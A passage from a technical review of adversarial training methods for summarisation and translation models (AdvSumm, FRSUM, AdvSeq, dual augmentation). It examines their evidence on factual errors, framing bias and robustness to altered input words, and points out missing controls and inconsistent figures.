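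Gupta and colleagues' error examples show that AdvSumm's summaries can still contain invented facts. One summary of a shooting at a Texas church says that a gunman killed two people and wounded three others. The source article, as printed in the paper, mentions no wounded people. It also reports that a member of the church's security team shot the gunman dead, which the summary leaves out. They attribute most of the remaining framing bias to hallucination but give no count. In the DACA example, the summary differs from the reference only in its title, which is less neutral than the reference's "Reports Say DACA Is Over".

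### FRSUM's measure of factual robustness

Wu and colleagues designed FRSUM to reduce factual errors directly. They first defined a measure of how easily a model confuses one fact with another:

1. A program takes a name or number s from the reference summary, together with the words before it, $p_s$.
2. It collects all other names and numbers in the article as a set of wrong answers, $A_s$.
3. The model reads the article and $p_s$, and the program compares the probabilities of the correct and wrong answers, token by token.

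The attack succeeds if, for at least one length t up to the length of s, some wrong answer $s^a$ in $A_s$ satisfies

$$p(s^a_{1:t} \mid p_s, H) > p(s_{1:t} \mid p_s, H),$$

where $s_{1:t}$ stands for the first t tokens of s. Suppose the correct name has two tokens, and the model gives probability 0.40 to the first and 0.38 to both together. A wrong name has 0.45 for its first token and 0.10 for both. The complete correct name is more probable, but the attack succeeds at the first token, where greedy decoding would choose the wrong name.

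The measure is the percentage of names and numbers for which an attack succeeds, so lower is better. The attack, which Wu and colleagues call adversarial, leaves the article and H unchanged, so the result shows whether the model ranks facts correctly on ordinary text. It doesn't directly measure robustness to perturbations.

On XSum, attacks succeeded for 26.7% of names and numbers with BART and 37.3% with T5. Wu and colleagues compared five models on two datasets and found a correlation of 0.57 between the attack success rate and the share of summaries that human judges found incorrect. However, ROUGE-L ranked the models in the same order as the judges on both datasets, apart from one tie. Better models made fewer errors of every kind, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer the attack success rate to a general quality score.

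### FRSUM's results

FRSUM combines its perturbation of H with a contrast loss, the penalty for ranking a wrong name or number too high. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning. Higher FactCC and SummaC scores indicate better factual consistency:

| Model and dataset | Successful attacks (%) | FactCC | SummaC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum | 26.7 → 24.3 | 23.64 → 25.52 | 25.72 → 25.80 | 36.88 → 36.76 |
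| BART, CNN/DM | 29.0 → 27.5 | 80.66 → 83.24 | 78.66 → 80.40 | 40.57 → 40.19 |
| T5, XSum | 37.3 → 35.7 | 23.93 → 24.86 | 22.97 → 23.12 | 33.10 → 33.48 |
| T5, CNN/DM | 37.5 → 36.4 | 75.32 → 76.43 | 74.76 → 74.82 | 40.18 → 39.69 |

The improvements are small but consistent, and ROUGE-L changes by less than half a point. SummaC rises clearly only for BART on CNN/DM.

Two annotators also counted the factual errors in 100 T5 summaries from each dataset. The target errors are the kinds that FRSUM was designed to prevent, mainly wrong names and numbers. For comparison, they rated CLIFF, which trains a model to distinguish correct summaries from artificially corrupted ones, and ContrastSel, which uses a classifier to select the most faithful of several summaries:

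| Method | Target errors, XSum | All errors, XSum | Target errors, CNN/DM | All errors, CNN/DM | FactCC, CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 51.5 | 103.5 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 75.32 |
| CLIFF | 45.0 | 97.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 74.82 |
| ContrastSel | 45.5 | 96.5 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 73.55 |
| FRSUM | 41.0 | 92.5 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 76.43 |

On CNN/DM, FRSUM nearly halved the target errors. If errors occur independently, this reduction is about twice its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it. On XSum, the difference is only about one standard error, and the annotators agreed less (kappa was 0.45, compared with 0.70 on CNN/DM; 1 is perfect agreement).

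Wu and colleagues give the reduction on XSum as 17.5% in the text and 18.4% in the table, but the counts of 51.5 and 41.0 imply 20.4%. A misprint may have contributed to the discrepancy. The table lists 20.3 name errors for FRSUM, which can't be the average of two whole numbers. Replacing it with 18.5 makes both the target errors and the total add up.

CLIFF and ContrastSel both reduced the errors that annotators found on CNN/DM, yet their FactCC scores were lower than T5's. Small changes in FactCC, including FRSUM's 1.1-point gain on T5, are therefore weak evidence about the number of errors.

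The printed examples also show that the errors are hard to count. One article describes a cat with three gunshot wounds, two in the shoulder and one in the leg. Ordinary T5 wrote that the cat was shot twice in the leg. The FRSUM summary has the correct number but places the cat "in a crossfire". In the article, the owner only worries that children could have been hit in the crossfire. Wu and colleagues mark an error only in the first summary.

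### Which part of FRSUM helps

Wu and colleagues also trained T5 with each part of FRSUM alone. In the version without the contrast loss, they applied the perturbation to the ordinary training loss, which makes it the closest to plain encoder-output training:

| T5 training | FactCC, XSum | SummaC, XSum | FactCC, CNN/DM | SummaC, CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 23.0 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
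| Contrast loss only | 24.2 | 22.8 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| Perturbation only | 24.4 | 22.6 | 74.3 | 72.9 |
| Both | 24.9 | 23.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 |

The perturbation alone lowered both measures of factual consistency on CNN/DM, but raised one and lowered the other on XSum. Wu and colleagues conclude that the two parts can work separately. The successful-attack percentages support this conclusion (on CNN/DM, the perturbation alone reduced the percentage from 37.5% to 37.0%), but the FactCC scores on CNN/DM do not.

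Each part might work only with the other, but differences of one or two points could also come from variation between training runs. Either way, FRSUM's results are not evidence that encoder-output training improves factual accuracy without the contrast loss. The annotators didn't rate the separate versions.

### Missing controls

Neither study reports repeated training runs, summary lengths or a comparison with random noise at the encoder output. Neither tests the models on articles that an algorithm has altered to cause errors.

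Without a random-noise control, the improvements could come from noisy training in general, in which case computing a gradient would be unnecessary. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) introduced R3F, the random-noise method from the AdvGrad comparison. On sentence classification, R3F matched or beat adversarial methods with less computation. It also raised BART's ROUGE-1 score from 39.29 to 40.45 on Gigaword, a set of news sentences paired with headlines.

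In Wu and colleagues' comparison on XSum, R3F raised BART's FactCC score from 23.64 to 26.10, while FRSUM raised it to 25.52. These gains may not reflect fewer errors, because QuestEval hardly changed with R3F and SummaC hardly changed with FRSUM. R3F isn't an exact control, because it adds noise at the embeddings and uses a different loss. Takase and Kiyono had asked researchers in 2021 to include simple perturbations as baselines. Nobody has published a comparison like this for the effect of encoder-output training on bias.

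Fine-tuning the same model twice can give noticeably different results. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a paraphrase classifier with ten random seeds. With an improved form of ordinary fine-tuning, the best run had an accuracy of 91.1%, and the median was 89.1%. In summarisation, the FactCC score of ordinary BART on CNN/DM is 80.66 in the FRSUM paper and 76.09 in the AdvSeq paper. This difference is larger than any FactCC gain from FRSUM. Wu and colleagues report significance tests, but a test across summaries from one trained model doesn't account for variation between models.

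For AdvSumm, the baseline is also uncertain. Gupta and colleagues' ordinary BART gave a wrong nationality in 5.61% of summaries, while Ladhak and colleagues' BART, also trained on XSum, did so in 12.87%. The definitions differ slightly, but Gupta and colleagues count any wrong nationality, which should make their rate higher. The gap of 7.3 points is nearly twice AdvSumm's reduction of 3.85 points. The gap may come from training or generation settings as well as chance, so the reduction could still be real. Repeated runs with identical settings would show how much of it is reliable. The fall in arousal is less likely to be due to chance, because it is large and occurred in both models.

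Shorter summaries have fewer opportunities for errors or charged words. With Lee and colleagues' filter, length could explain AdvSumm's entire arousal result. Suppose the reference and BART's ordinary summary have 100 words each and share 46. The ROUGE-1 score is then 46, and the summary has 54 other words that can add to its arousal score. A 58-word summary that shares 34 words with the reference has a ROUGE-1 score of 43 and only 24 such words. If the wording of both summaries is equally charged, arousal falls by 56%, as it did for BART with AdvSumm.

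For Flan-T5, a 44-word summary with about 30 shared words would fit both scores. The earlier estimate from ROUGE, which made shortening an unlikely explanation, doesn't hold with the filter because it assumed that every charged word counts. Length is less of a concern for FRSUM, because the annotators ranked its summaries most informative slightly more often than T5's (42.5% against 40.0% on CNN/DM).

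**Attacked articles.** Gupta and colleagues attribute AdvSumm's effect to robustness, but they did not measure whether the trained models are more robust. The swapped names change the input, but no algorithm selected them to cause the most damage. *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack suited to measuring this. It finds the source word that receives the most attention from BART's decoder, excluding names of people and places, then picks a replacement with a language model and the gradient, much as Cheng, Jiang and Macherey did for translation. In one article, changing "government" to "party" made BART write that Obama urged voters to back the economic policies of the "gop", the opposing Republican party.

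Robustness would be a more plausible explanation for AdvSumm's lower bias scores if its models resisted such attacks better than ordinary ones. Otherwise, the lower scores would need another explanation, such as shorter summaries or more copying.

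## Whether encoder-output training protects against changed words

Encoder-output training perturbs the encoder output H of the original text, so the model never trains on text with changed words. Whether this training protects against typos, or against words changed to mislead a summariser, therefore depends on how those changes affect H.

### When an edit falls within the radius

Write Enc(x) for the encoder output of a text x, and let x′ be the same text after an edit. The edit changes the decoder's input by the matrix

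$$\Delta = \mathrm{Enc}(x') - \mathrm{Enc}(x).$$

If every entry of Δ lies between −ε and ε, then Δ is one of the perturbations that an L∞ bound allows. A model that keeps its loss low throughout the ball then also keeps it low on x′. (FGSM trains on only one point of the ball, so in practice even an edit inside it may do harm.)

Suppose H has two tokens and two columns, and a synonym replaces the first token:

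| | Original H | H after the edit | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (1.00, 0.20) | (1.40, −0.05) | (0.40, −0.25) |
| Token 2 | (0.50, −0.30) | (0.53, −0.28) | (0.03, 0.02) |

This edit is far outside AdvSumm's ball of radius ε = 0.01, because its largest entry is 40 times ε. The second token's row also moves by up to three times ε, even though the word stays the same, because self-attention carries information into it from the first token.

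Some edits don't correspond to any Δ. A misspelt word often splits into more tokens than the correct one, which gives the new H more rows than the old one, so no matrix added to the old H can produce it. Inserting or deleting a word also changes the number of rows.

Protection can still extend beyond the ball. If the loss is roughly linear, the edit raises it by about g · Δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to H. This rise has an upper limit:

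$$g\cdot\Delta \;\le\; \lVert g\rVert_1\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_\infty .$$

Suppose g is (0.3, −0.4) for the first token and (0.1, 0) for the second. Then ‖g‖₁ is 0.8, so the limit on the predicted rise is 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32, and the predicted rise itself is 0.22. Encoder-output training lowers ‖g‖₁. If it halves every entry of g, the predicted rise falls to 0.11, but the edit is still 40 times too large for the ball.

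This gain may not hold, because the linear approximation may fail over such a distance and training may enlarge Δ. If the encoder learns to place the two texts twice as far apart, the predicted rise returns to 0.22. This may be why DeepSC became more vulnerable to attacks on its embeddings.

A larger radius doesn't easily solve this, because the ball contains changes in every direction, regardless of their meaning. Suppose a synonym moves H by 0.40 and a different number in the article moves it by 0.30. A ball that contains the synonym also contains the different number, so training on the whole ball teaches the decoder to write the old number when the article gives the new one. A ball that reached from the article about Ram Gupta to the one about Minh Nguyen would train the model to write "Ram Gupta" for both. The summary should use the name in the article without changing the nationality,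 but a limit on the size of the change to H cannot specify which of the two should stay the same.

### Measured distances between words

Gupta and colleagues don't report Δ for any edit, so readers can't tell from their results which changed words, if any, lie within their radius. Other studies have measured related distances, mostly between embeddings.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on how much a model's attention can change under small perturbations. To put their perturbation radii in context, they measured the L∞ distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small encoder, to its nearest neighbour. The median distance was 0.106, the closest pair was 0.030 apart, and 80% of the distances were between 0.072 and 0.134.

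In this model, an embedding-level perturbation with a radius of 0.01 could not turn any token into another. It would cover a third of the smallest distance between a token and its nearest neighbour, and about a tenth of the median. A sensible replacement may be farther away still, because it need not be the nearest neighbour. Zhang and colleagues use radii of 0.001 to 0.002 and state that they are studying continuous perturbations, not word substitutions. Their distances can't be compared directly with AdvSumm's radius, which applies to the encoder outputs of BART and Flan-T5.

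Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, checked whether adversarial perturbations ever amount to changing a word. They perturbed the embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B, a decoder-only model, with one gradient step and an L2 radius of 0.1 for the whole text. They mapped each perturbed vector to the token with the most similar embedding. On all six tasks, which included summarising XSum articles, every vector mapped back to its original token.

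None of the perturbed vectors came close to matching a different token. Even in the closest case, the cosine similarity to the original token was 0.07 higher than to any other token. One reason is that the limit on the perturbation applies to the whole text, which leaves very little for each token unless the gradient concentrates on a few of them. The average token moved by only 0.0013 in long XSum articles, compared with 0.0075 in tweets.

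Both results concern embeddings, which don't determine Δ because the encoder can bring the vectors of two words together or push them apart. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, studied this in the encoders of four kinds of translation model (OPUS-MT, M2M100, MBART and NLLB). They put one wrong article, preposition or noun number into each sentence and compared the vectors of the wrong and correct words after every encoder layer.

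The distance generally shrank from layer to layer, although for prepositions it grew again in the deeper layers. The encoder thus removes part of a grammatical error before the decoder receives H. It may treat words that differ in meaning differently, since moving "four" towards "nine" would lose information that the translation needs.

This study does concern encoder states, but it measures distance as 1 − CKA, which is not in the same units as ε. CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures whether two sets of vectors have the same internal pattern of similarities. If every wrong word's vector equalled the correct one plus the same large offset, the CKA distance would be zero even though every vector had moved far. The measure also covers only the changed word's row, while Δ covers all rows.

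Δ would be easy to measure. For a set of edits that keep the number of tokens the same, a program would run the trained encoder on both versions of each text, subtract the outputs and record the largest entry. It should do this separately for synonyms and for edits that change a fact. If Δ exceeds ε for most synonyms, coverage can't explain any robustness the model has. If both kinds of edit change H by similar amounts, no radius will separate them.

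### Who could change the encoder output directly

An attacker who can only submit text can change H only to a matrix that the encoder produces from some text. To add an arbitrary δ to H, an attacker has to modify the encoder's output before it reaches the decoder.

An attacker can alter the encoder output H before it reaches the decoder when the two run on different machines, as in Slim and colleagues' radio system. A phone that ran the encoder and sent H to a server for decoding would have a similar weak point. On a single server, an attacker who could overwrite H in memory could usually also overwrite the finished summary, and so would not need a subtle perturbation.

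In summarisation, the perturbation is therefore usually a way to train the model. Neither AdvSumm nor FRSUM has to withstand an attacker who can directly alter H. A matched attack, which perturbs H at test time as well, would still be a useful check that training has worked as intended, but only tests with changed words can show that the model resists them.

### Continuous perturbations and word changes in the same experiment

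Several studies compared training on continuous perturbations with training on changed words under otherwise similar conditions. All of them applied the continuous perturbations to the source embeddings, so none tests encoder-output training. Their results for continuous training are probably better than encoder-output training would achieve, because perturbing the embeddings also trains the encoder.

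**AdvSeq on ordinary articles.** Wu and colleagues trained BART with AdvGrad (their continuous perturbation), with word swaps, and with both. In summarisation, a program replaces the 15% of source tokens with the largest gradients, using the direction of the gradient to choose the replacements, much as Cheng, Jiang and Macherey did. The altered text is not always good English. In one article, "County Londonderry school" became "The Londond school", and "struck by a girl" became "was strike girls".

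| Training | XSum ROUGE-L | XSum QuestEval | CNN/DM ROUGE-L | CNN/DM QuestEval | CNN/DM FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.88 | 45.89 | 40.79 | 51.15 | 76.09 |
| Continuous perturbation | 37.81 | 47.82 | 41.36 | 50.67 | 75.06 |
| Word swaps | 37.21 | 47.25 | 41.35 | 51.21 | 74.46 |
| Both (AdvSeq) | 37.69 | 47.61 | 41.79 | 51.50 | 72.43 |

On unaltered input, neither kind of training has a clear lead. On XSum, the continuous perturbation did best alone, and adding swaps did not help. On CNN/DM, each method raised ROUGE-L by about 0.6 points, and together they raised it by 1.0. AdvSeq has the highest CNN/DM score on one measure of factual consistency, QuestEval, but the lowest on the other, FactCC. For describing people from tables of facts, the PARENT score rose from 56.40 to 56.81 with the continuous perturbation, 56.94 with swaps and 57.33 with both.

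**AdvSeq on attacked articles.** Wu and colleagues also tested AdvSeq on texts altered by their word-swap attack. Its scores fell less than those of the other systems and were the best on almost all measures. In dialogue, its Hit@1 score did not fall. They compared the complete method with baselines, so the result doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the continuous part. The word swaps used in training also resemble the attack, since both choose replacements by their embeddings.

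AdvSeq resisted the attack in one example but not in another. After the attack on the article about the internet court in Hangzhou, BART moved the court to South Korea, while AdvSeq still placed it in China. In a table about the French diplomat Achille Raffray, the attack changed his first name, his occupation and the months of his birth and death. Both models then wrote that he was born in Rio de Janeiro, although the table gives no place of birth. Before the attack, both had written Paris.

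**Random word replacement in translation.** Takase and Kiyono tested how well their English-German models coped with wrong words. They replaced 10% of the words in each test sentence with random words from the vocabulary and compared the output with the translation of the original sentence. The table gives the average BLEU scores of the larger Transformer:

| Training | Unchanged text | 10% of words replaced | Loss | Training time |
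|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.88 | 17.80 | 9.08 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial perturbation of embeddings | 27.34 | 18.08 | 9.26 | 3.0 |
| Word dropout | 27.52 | 18.56 | 8.96 | 1.0 |
| Replacement with random words | 27.57 | 18.93 | 8.64 | 1.0 |
| Replacement with similar words | 27.37 | 23.13 | 4.24 | 1.1 |
| Similar words and word dropout | 27.57 | 23.58 | 3.99 | 1.1 |

In Takase and Kiyono's experiments, the adversarially trained model translates slightly better in general than the ordinary model but is no less sensitive to wrong words. It scores 0.46 points higher on unchanged text and only 0.28 points higher on altered text. When 1% or 5% of the words are replaced, its score also falls by almost the same amount as the ordinary model's. Because every method scored higher than ordinary training on altered text, Takase and Kiyono conclude that all of them improved robustness, but that comparison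 doesn't account for the adversarially trained model's higher score on unchanged text.

Replacement with similar words more than halved the loss. During training, this method ignores the context and draws each replacement with a probability that grows with the dot product of the two words' embeddings. Replacement with random words resembles the test most closely but helped very little, so resemblance to the test alone doesn't explain why word-level training works better. Takase and Kiyono don't explain why similar words helped so much more than random ones.

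**Embedding noise and word replacement.** *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation* compares two versions of one training method for a recurrent Chinese-English model. The first adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to all source embeddings. The second replaces about 20% of the source words, with a preference for similar ones. The test changed up to five words per sentence:

| Training | Unchanged | 5 words replaced | 5 words swapped with a neighbour | 5 words deleted |
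|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.38 | 21.03 | 32.96 | 28.65 |
| Embedding noise | 44.44 | 24.57 | 35.81 | 30.90 |
| Word replacement | 43.57 | 30.42 | 36.16 | 31.77 |

Training with embedding noise gave the best translations of unchanged text. But with five words replaced, this model lost 19.9 BLEU points, compared with 20.4 for the ordinary model and 13.2 for the model trained on replaced words. The losses from deleted words were much closer: 13.5 for the noise model and 11.8 for the replaced-word model, neither of which was trained on deletions, and 12.7 for the ordinary model. The noise was random, so an adversarial perturbation might have done better.

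The two translation experiments gave closely matching results. Continuous perturbations raised overall translation quality, while training on replaced words also reduced the damage from replacements. Both tests count any departure from the original translation as an error, which favours models that predict the original word from context. Predicting the original word is right for typing errors and misheard speech, but not when the writer meant the new word.

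Chen and colleagues trained BART to summarise news using articles altered by their own attack and continuous changes to the decoder's states, a combination they call dual augmentation. To change the states, they average the embeddings of all words the model considers likely at each position and feed these averages through the decoder. They then mix the resulting states into the ordinary ones at a randomly chosen layer, with a weight of 30%. This method does not search for the direction of change that would harm the model most. A KL term keeps predictions on altered inputs close to those on the originals.

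The test attack changed one word per text in Gigaword and 5% of the tokens in CNN/DM. The table gives ROUGE-1 and QuestEval scores on attacked texts:

| Training | Gigaword ROUGE-1 | Gigaword QuestEval | CNN/DM ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 35.23 | 22.37 | 36.45 |
| R3F (random embedding noise) | 35.69 | 23.42 | 37.28 |
| Dual augmentation | 38.15 | 28.17 | 42.17 |
| – without attacked articles | 36.71 | 25.76 | |
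| – without the decoder change | 37.36 | 25.79 | |
| – without the KL term | 37.21 | 25.87 | |

Adding random noise to the embeddings raised ROUGE-1 by less than one point on either dataset, while dual augmentation raised it by 2.9 and 5.7 points. Removing the attacked articles from training lowered ROUGE-1 most. For QuestEval, all three parts of the method were about equally important, so the benefits of changed words and continuous changes can add up. Chen and colleagues used the same attack to create training and test articles, which gives their method an advantage over the others. They also added human typing errors to 30% of the training data.

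They also measured distances inside the network, but in the decoder rather than in H. For 20 texts, the average Euclidean distance between the states for the original and attacked versions grew from 1.8 in the first decoder layer of ordinary BART to 2.5 in the last, so the decoder amplified the effect of an attack. After dual augmentation, the distance in the last layer was 1.9. Encoder-output training could in principle reduce this amplification, since it trains the decoder on disturbed input.

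### Results from decoder-only models

As in He and colleagues' experiments with classifiers, training on continuous perturbations has protected some decoder-only models against token-level attacks with far less computation than training on those attacks. So a model doesn't always need to be trained on changed tokens to resist them.

Liu and colleagues offer weaker support. They tested Llama 3.2 3B under five kinds of attack after it had learned six tasks in sequence. Adding embedding-level adversarial training raised the average score from 37.5 to 43.2 and required about 25% more computation. However, four of the attacks perturbed the embeddings, as the training had. Only one changed words, using synonyms and typing errors to alter 5% of the words in generation tasks and 10% in classification tasks. Liu and colleagues report only the average over all five attacks, so the gain may come entirely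 from the embedding attacks.

In the SecPO experiments of October 2026, by contrast, six configurations of continuous training did no better than training on static text examples. Static examples need no inner step during training, so in such a case the continuous method also loses its computational advantage.

Adversarial training that works for classifiers may not work for summarisation. A classifier's label can stay the same despite large changes in its hidden states, but a summary has to change when a change in H means a different name or number. The changes that should leave a summary the same are therefore closer in size to those that should alter it.

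### Training the encoder on edited text

The limit on an edit's damage, ‖g‖₁‖Δ‖∞, is the product of the decoder's sensitivity, ‖g‖₁, and the size of the change in the encoder's outputs, ‖Δ‖∞. Encoder-output training targets the decoder's sensitivity. Training the encoder to give similar outputs for a text and an edited version of it can instead reduce the change in those outputs.

*Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation* does this with its discriminator, which receives one encoder output at a time and estimates the probability D that it comes from an unaltered sentence. Its loss for a pair of sentences is

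$$L_{\text{inv}} = -\log D(\mathrm{Enc}(x)) - \log\big(1 - D(\mathrm{Enc}(x'))\big).$$

If D is 0.9 for the original and 0.2 for the altered sentence, the loss is 0.33. The discriminator learns to lower this loss. The training program reverses the sign of the gradient before passing it to the encoder, so the encoder learns to raise the loss. In the experiment, the discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68. Guessing gives 0.69 per sentence, so the discriminator could no longer tell original and altered sentences apart.

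The discriminator never compares the two outputs of a pair, so the encoder could satisfy it by giving an altered sentence an output that resembles the one for a different, unaltered sentence. Two translation losses prevent this by training the model to produce the same correct translation from both x and x′. On unchanged text, BLEU was 41.38 with ordinary training, 42.93 with both translation losses and 43.57 with the discriminator as well. Most of the gain came from training the model to translate altered sentences. The paper doesn't report the same comparison on altered text, where the discriminator might matter more.

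Newer models may not need a discriminator. Issam and colleagues fine-tuned translation models on sentences with grammatical errors, using the ordinary loss and updating only the encoder. The table shows how many points one error per sentence cost in English-Spanish translation, on COMET's scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Error | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on correct text | Fine-tuned on errors |
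|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | Article | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| NLLB | Noun number | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| NLLB | Preposition | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| M2M100 | Article | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| M2M100 | Noun number | 0.88 | 1.07 | 0.08 |
| M2M100 | Preposition | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Fine-tuning on correct sentences barely helped, so the improvement comes from training on errors and not from more practice with the dataset's parliamentary speeches. Translations of correct sentences were about as good after either kind of fine-tuning. In most cases, the CKA distance between the encoder's representations of wrong and correct words fell almost to zero. No loss term directly reduced this distance. The encoder learned to do so because both versions of a sentence had the same correct translation.

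Issam and colleagues also found that updating only the encoder gave about the same robustness as updating the whole model, but updating only the decoder or only the cross-attention did not. This is evidence against relying on encoder-output training to protect against changed words, since only the decoder receives the perturbations in that training.

CMRT (February 2026) joins continuous perturbations to a different kind of input. It uses adversarial text embeddings to train speech translation.

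Training an encoder to ignore edits can make it ignore changes in meaning. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the attack changed "wildfire" to "bonfire" in a report about a ski resort. A competing model wrote that winds were pushing a bonfire towards the resort, while the model with dual augmentation wrote "wildfire". Chen and colleagues count this as a success because "wildfire" was the word in the original text. But a reader with only the altered text would see a summary that contradicts it. If the encoder gives the same H for both versions, the decoder has no information about which word the article contains.

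Edits to the input text therefore have to preserve its meaning, or the target text has to change with them. For the nationality errors that AdvSumm addresses, a program could replace "Ram Gupta" with "Minh Nguyen" in both the article and the reference summary and leave the nationality unchanged. The model would then learn the distinction that a ball around H can't express. But this requires lists of names, which Gupta and colleagues wanted to avoid, and more computation. Adding one edited copy of every article doubles the computation for ordinary fine-tuning, far more than encoder-output training adds for a long article.
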